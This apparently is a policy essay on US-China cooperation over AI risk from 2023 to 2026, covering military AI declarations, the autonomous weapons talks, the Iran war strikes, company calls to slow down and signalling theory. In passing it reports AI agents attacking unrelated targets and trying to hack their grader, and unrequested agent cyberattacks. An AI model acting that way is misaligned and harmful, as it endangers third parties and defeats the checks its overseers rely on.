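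At A Coruña, on 4 and 5 February 2026, the United States and China declined to join a declaration on the military use of AI. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that about a third of the countries present had agreed to the text. The number later rose, and the list in Spain's Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names. It includes Britain, France and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, but not the United States, China or Russia.

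The A Coruña text, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), opens by pairing benefits with risks, as civilian AI declarations do. It states that military AI can reduce soldiers' exposure to danger, improve the protection of civilians and support better-informed decisions, but that its use "can present risks across various facets of the military domain". The United States and China had both accepted such pairings before, so this one is unlikely to have deterred them from endorsing the text. RSIS blames lost momentum after the summit was delayed from 2025, and worsening relations between the United States and China and between the United States and Europe. Some delegates told Reuters that uncertainty about transatlantic ties had made their governments hesitate to sign anything jointly.

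According to Dawn, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves relative to their adversaries. He also thought fast progress in Russia and China made work on responsible use more urgent. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, that urgency would not change a government's incentive to avoid restrictions. The 45 signatories evidently expect some benefit from the text, perhaps because affirming human responsibility for AI weapons, one of its 20 principles, requires little change from a careful army.

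### The votes and the review conference

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. The United States voted for it, Russia voted against it, and China abstained. The resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views.

On 29 October 2026, the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on whether the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons should "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The result was 163 votes in favour, five against and nine abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, but China did not. The United States had previously supported discussing the subject but now opposed negotiations.

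The decision belonged to the convention's parties, who met in Geneva from 16 November. They could work from a report that an expert group had adopted by consensus on 4 September, after what its chair described to delegates as "an intensive three-year period of work", according to a United Nations transcript. The group's draft rules used the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which received particular attention in the 2025 sessions, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The qualifier "context-appropriate" is sensible, because a gun that defends a ship at sea needs less supervision than a drone over a city, but it also lets each army decide what its context requires.

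Supporters and opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons disagree about whether existing law is enough. Russia, the United States and others argue that it is, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Commanders must already distinguish soldiers from civilians and call off an attack that would do excessive harm to civilians, whatever weapon they use. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) gives the best answer to this argument. It warns that users of autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. A commander who doesn't know the target can't weigh the harm to the people near it. This seems a strong reason for new limits on weapons that roam widely or wait for days, but a weaker one for limits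 on a gun that fires only at missiles.

Outsiders learned a good deal about the successive drafts in Geneva. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the text through the last days:

1. The starting proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a clear majority supported it.
2. By Thursday evening "consider and formulate" stood beside "negotiate" as an alternative, and "instrument or instruments" beside "protocol".
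3. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
4. At about two on Saturday morning the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly insisted on the last two changes and gave its delegates no instructions to accept any negotiations. Løvold clearly favours a treaty and relies partly on informal talk. But *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, also attributes the weaker outcome to Russian opposition. It lists the United States and Israel as opponents of binding rules, which about 100 countries wanted. Neither account names China among the opponents.

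The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write an instrument, and the parties will then decide whether to make it binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Swiss hosts called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss have a point, because no earlier mandate could have achieved more under the consensus rule. But the same rule will apply in 2028, so either Washington or Moscow can block a protocol then.

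| Text or vote | Support | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, February 2023 | More than 50 states | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states by late 2024 | Led | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 for, 4 against, 11 abstaining | For | Abstained | Against |
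| REAIM Blueprint, September 2024 | 60 states | Endorsed | Refused | Refused |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Two states | Affirmed | Affirmed | Not involved |
| Resolution 80/23 on AI and nuclear weapons, 2025 | Adopted | Against or abstained | Against or abstained | Against or abstained |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, February 2026 | 45 states | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
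| Committee vote on autonomous weapons, October 2026 | 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstaining | Against | Not against | Against |
| Review conference, November 2026 | Consensus | Opposed binding rules | Joined the consensus | Opposed negotiations |

### The Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Officials and suppliers said that humans made the decisions. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly ran in Maven at the time, and the company's head, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision.

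One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Amodei said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the software chose the school, people chose it because of an outdated record, or both.

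Bessent's narrowest version of the Shenzhen understanding would have required nothing new of the American forces, because a president ordered the war. Even a rule that a person must approve each strike could have made little difference. If an officer spent half an hour on each of 1,000 targets, the work would take 500 hours, or about 21 people on duty around the clock. A large army can afford that. If the officer spent two minutes on each, two people could do it. Both armies could truthfully report that a human had approved every strike. (The pace may also mislead, since planners can prepare targets months before a war.)

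The rule might have saved the school only if it had specified what the officer does. The officer would need to see the date and source of the information behind a target, have recent images of any building that civilians might use, and be free to delay a strike without proving that the target was wrong. If the reports of ignored warnings are correct, somebody had doubts but lacked the power to act on them. A right to intervene would help only if the people who receive such warnings had it.

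Accountability would have been the most demanding requirement. It would have required a record of what the software recommended, what the officer saw and how long the officer took to decide, and an investigator outside the chain of command would have needed access to it. Armed forces resist this because the record would show an enemy how they find targets. But they could publish the findings about a single strike without revealing their method.

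Defenders of military AI could point out that people make the same mistakes without it. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had relied on outdated maps and databases. An intelligence officer questioned the target beforehand, but the strike went ahead. The comparison is fair with regard to outdated information, and because humans made every decision, it is also a reason to doubt any promise that requires only that a human be present. It is a weaker defense of faster systems, since a commander who strikes 1,000 targets in a day has more old records to check and less time to hear objections.

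The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others over the 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but Beijing never accepted that the bombing was an accident. If an AI-assisted US strike killed Chinese citizens, an assurance from Washington that a human had been involved would probably be no more convincing to Chinese officials, unless they could see how the target was selected.

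## Whether agreement on risk changed what governments did

Governments could keep most of the AI commitments they have signed without changing what they do. For example, an army can promise human control when people already approve its strikes. Whether governments kept a commitment therefore matters less than whether it led them to do something they would not have done otherwise.

In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom responded to colleagues who had found that states nearly always comply with their treaties. They argued that states mostly join treaties that require little beyond what they already intend to do, so high compliance may only mean that the cooperation is shallow. By this measure, a limit that kept a profitable AI model off the market would be deep cooperation, unlike a promise to hold another meeting.

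Researchers cannot observe what governments would have done without the 2023 Bletchley summit, so they have to rely on indirect evidence: whether a government had already planned a measure, whether officials cited the summit declaration when they announced it, and whether governments that refused to sign did the same thing anyway. None of this evidence is conclusive. A minister may cite a declaration to lend weight to an old decision, or keep quiet about a rival's influence to avoid looking weak.

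There are also too few cases for statistical analysis. About sixteen relevant texts and meetings have involved the United States and China since 2023, and much else was happening around each. By the time of the September 2026 summit, AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, and AI executives had called for a slowdown. A tariff truce was close to expiring, Chinese developers had nearly caught up on benchmarks, and American midterm elections were about six weeks away. Any of these could have made an agreement on AI more likely.

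### Three explanations

Governments may have cooperated because they recognized the risk. In that case, officials saw a danger, understood that their rivals saw it too, and acted to reduce it. We would then expect measures that targeted that danger and continued when relations got worse.

Something else may have caused both the talk of risk and the cooperation. A shock, such as an AI model that finds flaws in banks' software, can alarm two governments separately. Or, when relations improve, officials can start looking for subjects they can agree on, and AI is a convenient one. In either case, the talks should start when the shock hits or relations improve, and stop when the alarm fades or relations worsen, whatever the governments have said about risk.

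Governments may also talk about risk as a bargaining tool. Beijing might hope to get chips, and a president might want something to announce. If so, the talk should come with demands and fade once the negotiation succeeds or fails.

| Period | Both on record about AI's risks | Relations | Recent shock | Official AI talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to May 2024 | Yes | Improving after the balloon dispute | Sudden progress in chatbots | One round |
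| June 2024 to October 2025 | Yes | Quarrel over chips, then a tariff war | None as alarming | None, though the presidents agreed on the nuclear statement |
| November 2025 to April 2026 | Yes | Tariff truce | Mythos, towards the end | None |
| May to November 2026 | Yes, though Trump played the risks down | Truce extended; "strategic stability" | Mythos, then rogue agents | Dialogue and warning channel agreed |

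Governments' recognition of AI's risks hardly changed over these three years, so it cannot explain why the talks stopped for more than two of them and then resumed. An essay on Tsinghua University's website calls that gap "remarkable", given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents there had been. Recognition may still have been necessary, since governments that saw no danger would hardly have proposed a channel for warnings about it.

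Better relations between the United States and China fit the timing better, but not perfectly. China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) describes a détente that began in October 2025, when the presidents met in Busan and agreed on a one-year tariff truce. No official AI talks followed for months. Then Anthropic released its Mythos model to a limited group of users. On 8 May 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander argued in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the security concerns Mythos had raised made this the time for a dialogue. The presidents agreed to one a week later, and both better relations and concern about Mythos seem to have been necessary.

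American and Chinese officials wanted stability for its own sake. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced in May that the two countries should build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and People's Daily Online's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) repeated the phrase in September. An assessment published by China's Fudan University (2026) credits this vision with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks.

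The trade talks were going less well. According to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), American officials complained that China was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of farm goods and was delivering too few rare earths. The talks had produced only a two-month extension of the truce, so both sides had reason to want something else to announce, and an AI dialogue required little from either of them.

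The simplest bargaining explanation, that Beijing talked about risk to get chips, looks weak. The Americans kept chips out of the September talks, and China agreed to the channel anyway. Washington then tightened its chip controls further in November. Beijing may have wanted something else, such as recognition as one of the world's two leading AI powers, which a dialogue between equals provides even if it does not reduce the risks.

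A shock and shared recognition of risk are not entirely separate explanations, because a shock usually works by changing what officials believe. But if Mythos and some worried bankers persuaded the US Treasury that AI was dangerous, the Treasury did not get that view from the Bletchley Declaration. The most likely account of 2026 seems to be that the thaw made talks possible, the shock made AI an urgent subject for them, and earlier joint texts contributed little that anyone can identify.

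### The companies' warnings and slowdown

On Saturday 12 September 2026, eight days before the New York talks, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier AI. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that Elon Musk endorsed the essay within about an hour, Sam Altman of OpenAI at lunchtime and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that evening. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

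Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, so progress might become too fast for anyone to control. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

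"Pacing" did not mean that companies would stop training models. Amodei wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it. The plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives evaluators from outside the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
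3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects would pull ahead. Berkowitz thought nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. The Tsinghua essay is more hopeful, and describes laboratory leaders on both sides of the Pacific as speaking more openly about preparing for artificial general intelligence.

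The companies' warnings cannot have caused the dialogue, because the presidents had agreed to it in May. They may have affected what it covered, since the Americans proposed a system of incident warnings on 20 September, when the rogue agents were still in the news. But Christian Ruhl had recommended such a system in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), just after the Geneva talks, and Bessent had spoken in May of a protocol against misuse. At most, the companies' warnings made an existing proposal more urgent.

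Trump was not persuaded, at least in public. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported his view that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns. During Xi's visit, Trump wrote that AI policy should stay "exactly where it is", relying on the Justice Department instead of new guardrails, and insisted that China took the same position. Xi then said that the two countries had a responsibility to manage AI. If recognition of risk influenced anyone in the American government that month, it was probably Bessent and the Treasury.

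The warnings seem to have had more effect on policy inside the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, four days after the summit. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, presents the one-page text as Washington's response to a run of safety failures and does not connect it to the talks with China. The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

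In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's own and that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also praised the White House for the incident hotline with China and urged it to keep the export controls. Evidently neither Amodei nor the administration saw a contradiction between warning a rival and denying it chips.

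### What changed at home

Governments had started on several of the best-known AI safety measures before they signed the Bletchley declaration. Britain gave its AI taskforce an initial £100 million in April 2023, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced on 26 October, six days before the Bletchley summit opened, that it would become a safety institute. President Biden signed the executive order on AI two days before the summit, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American safety institute in London on the opening day. The declaration cannot have caused any of these decisions, though the summit date probably hurried some of them, since ministers like to have something to announce at such meetings. Congress later allowed the American institute up to $10 million for 2024, a small fraction of the cost of training one frontier model.

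Joint testing is the clearest example of a measure that officials linked to a joint declaration. In April 2024 the American and British governments agreed that their institutes would test models together, and both said this followed through on commitments made at Bletchley. The institutes went on to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The two countries already share intelligence, so they might well have done this without a summit. A similar agreement between the United States and China would be much better evidence that a declaration can change what governments do.

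American testing rules have changed in response to domestic politics and particular shocks. Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirements in January 2025, although the United States had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and led a UN resolution that encouraged testing. Trump's June 2026 order, which introduced classified tests of frontier models, was more likely a response to Mythos than to the Beijing summit a month earlier. The tests measure the cyber abilities that banks had learned of through Mythos, and the presidents signed no text on AI at the summit.

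China had also begun regulating AI before Bletchley. Its rules on generative AI, which require security assessments for many public services, took effect in August 2023. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, and a year later it published a second version with more emphasis on loss of control. The committee linked the framework to China's own Global AI Governance Initiative, not to any text agreed with the United States. The two governments sometimes moved in the same direction, but each gave its own reasons.

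Chinese institutions may have responded more to the summits than to the texts. After other governments had formed a network of safety institutes, leading Chinese researchers presented the China AI Safety and Development Association at an event alongside the Paris summit in February 2025, which gave foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart to talk to. Two months earlier, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had made safety pledges similar to the ones companies had signed at Seoul. But practice has lagged behind. According to a column in Jewish World Review, Concordia, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year.

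The best evidence that China acted on a joint text concerns AI's benefits. In September 2024 it announced a plan to train officials and experts from developing countries in AI, and presented the plan as a way to carry out a UN resolution from that July. China had written the resolution and wanted to offer the training anyway, so even here the text may have changed little.

The warning channel and the exchange of information on testing were both still plans when Bessent spoke on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

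Neither government has accepted a limit on its own AI development in any joint text. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the governments to discuss a slower pace in September, but the two governments' published accounts of the summit don't mention one. The export controls that both proposed or tightened that autumn mostly limit what the other side can get.

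### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and can't be held to it. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same outcome. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road gain nothing by lying about which side they will take. Similarly, a government that wants help stopping a runaway AI agent has little reason to lie about where the agent is.

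Promises of restraint are less believable. In the stag hunt described earlier, a government benefits from its rival's restraint even if it races itself, so it would promise restraint whatever it intended to do. The economist Robert Aumann made this argument about such games in 1990. It helps explain why rivals can set up a warning line with ordinary diplomatic language but would need something stronger to agree on a limit.

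James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways for a government to make its intentions believable. It can sink costs, which means giving up something now that it cannot recover, as when it builds up its forces. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word, as when voters will punish a president for breaking a public commitment. Either signal works only if a bluffing government would lose too much by copying it. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely. The article is about threats, but much of its reasoning also applies to promises.

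A government could show that it takes AI risk seriously by accepting a loss up front, such as delaying a model its own army wanted. It could also bind itself with a law, or with a promise so exact that allies and voters would notice a breach. Trump's undefined "minimum guardrails" do neither. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is exact enough for a breach to be noticed, but neither leader gave anything up to make it. The chip rule of November 2026 imposed a cost on American exporters, but it showed Beijing that the United States was determined to compete.

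David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, applied the same test to the companies. According to Berkowitz, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the firms they are supposed to restrain. David Karpf, a critic from a different political direction, pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

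The companies did make some sacrifices. ABC News reported that Altman had scaled back OpenAI's development, and the company postponed its share sale to concentrate on safety. The delay was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators is better evidence of commitment, since a company that planned to ignore its own safety rules would not want outsiders checking. But Beijing can learn little from the actions of two American companies about what the US government would give up.

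### Whether the talks are worth having

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI valuable for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The record since 2023 supports her claim, but it applies to ambitious measures and does not rule out modest ones such as a warning line.

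Other sceptics think even modest talks carry a danger. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, from a free-market think tank in Washington, favours talking to Beijing but warns against drifting into enforceable limits, which other countries could use to catch up. It notes that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention both began with talks. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because American leaders chose those limits deliberately. On the opening day of the 1921 naval conference, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed scrapping named battleships, and President Nixon renounced biological weapons more than two years before the convention.

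Critics also charge that a rival uses talks to buy time or gather intelligence. If Beijing hoped to slow American companies while its own caught up, the talks have not helped it yet, because Washington has accepted no limit. Between May and September, Chinese developers narrowed the gap without such a limit. A Chinese sceptic could complain instead that the dialogue lets Washington look responsible while it keeps restricting chips. Bucknall and colleagues' ratings suggest that the worry about intelligence is more serious for joint work on testing.

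Defenders reply that warning lines and regular contact do not require trust. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argues that intense competition makes diplomacy essential, even if it is "quite modest at first". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing should form a habit of talking before they need it. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite American accusations of AI theft. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* proposes starting with exchanges of information that demand little of either side and building from there.

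The most detailed proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, calls for a permanent body that would define AI incidents, share information routinely, set rules for warnings and review each incident afterwards. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. They think such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit in practical ways.

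The maritime talks have lasted, although China cancelled them along with others in August 2022 and the officers did not meet again until April 2024. Their survival does not show that they changed conduct. In October 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. Without the talks there might have been more, or a collision that nobody could explain in time. Defenders' claim that the talks prevented crises is hard to prove, but the talks require so little that preventing even one crisis would justify them.

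### The cases compared

The table shows the levels of recognition that the United States and China reached together: mentioning a risk separately, using the same words for it, giving the same account of the danger, and being willing to give something up.

| Text or meeting | Level of recognition | Step of cooperation | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Second | Joint statement | None known |
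| Bletchley, November 2023 | Second, with a start on the third | Joint statement | Britain and the US tested models together; nothing similar between rivals |
| UN resolution, March 2024 | Second | Joint statement | None known |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | First | One round of talks | None; no further round for over two years |
| AI summit, Seoul, May 2024 | First | Exchange of information, without China | Network of safety institutes, without China; company pledges |
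| UN resolution, July 2024 | Second, barely | Joint statement | Chinese training for developing countries, which concerns benefits |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | First | Joint statement, without China | None known |
| Nuclear statement, Lima, November 2024 | Second | Joint statement | None known; neither side had to change anything |
| Paris, February 2025 | First | Joint statement, without the US | China presented its safety association alongside the summit |
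| UN panel and Dialogue, August 2025 | Second, with a means of reaching the third | Regular talks | The panel reported; the US came to oppose it |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | First | Joint statement, without either power | None known |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | Joint statement | None known |
| Trump-Xi summit, Beijing, May 2026 | First | Talks agreed | Talks began four months later |
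| Trump-Xi summit, Washington, September 2026 | Second, barely | Talks under way; exchange of information planned | No limits; the US tightened chip controls in November |
| Trump-Xi meeting, Shenzhen, November 2026 | First | Nothing beyond September | None known |
| Conference on autonomous weapons, Geneva, November 2026 | Second | Regular talks | None yet; an instrument is due by the end of 2028 |
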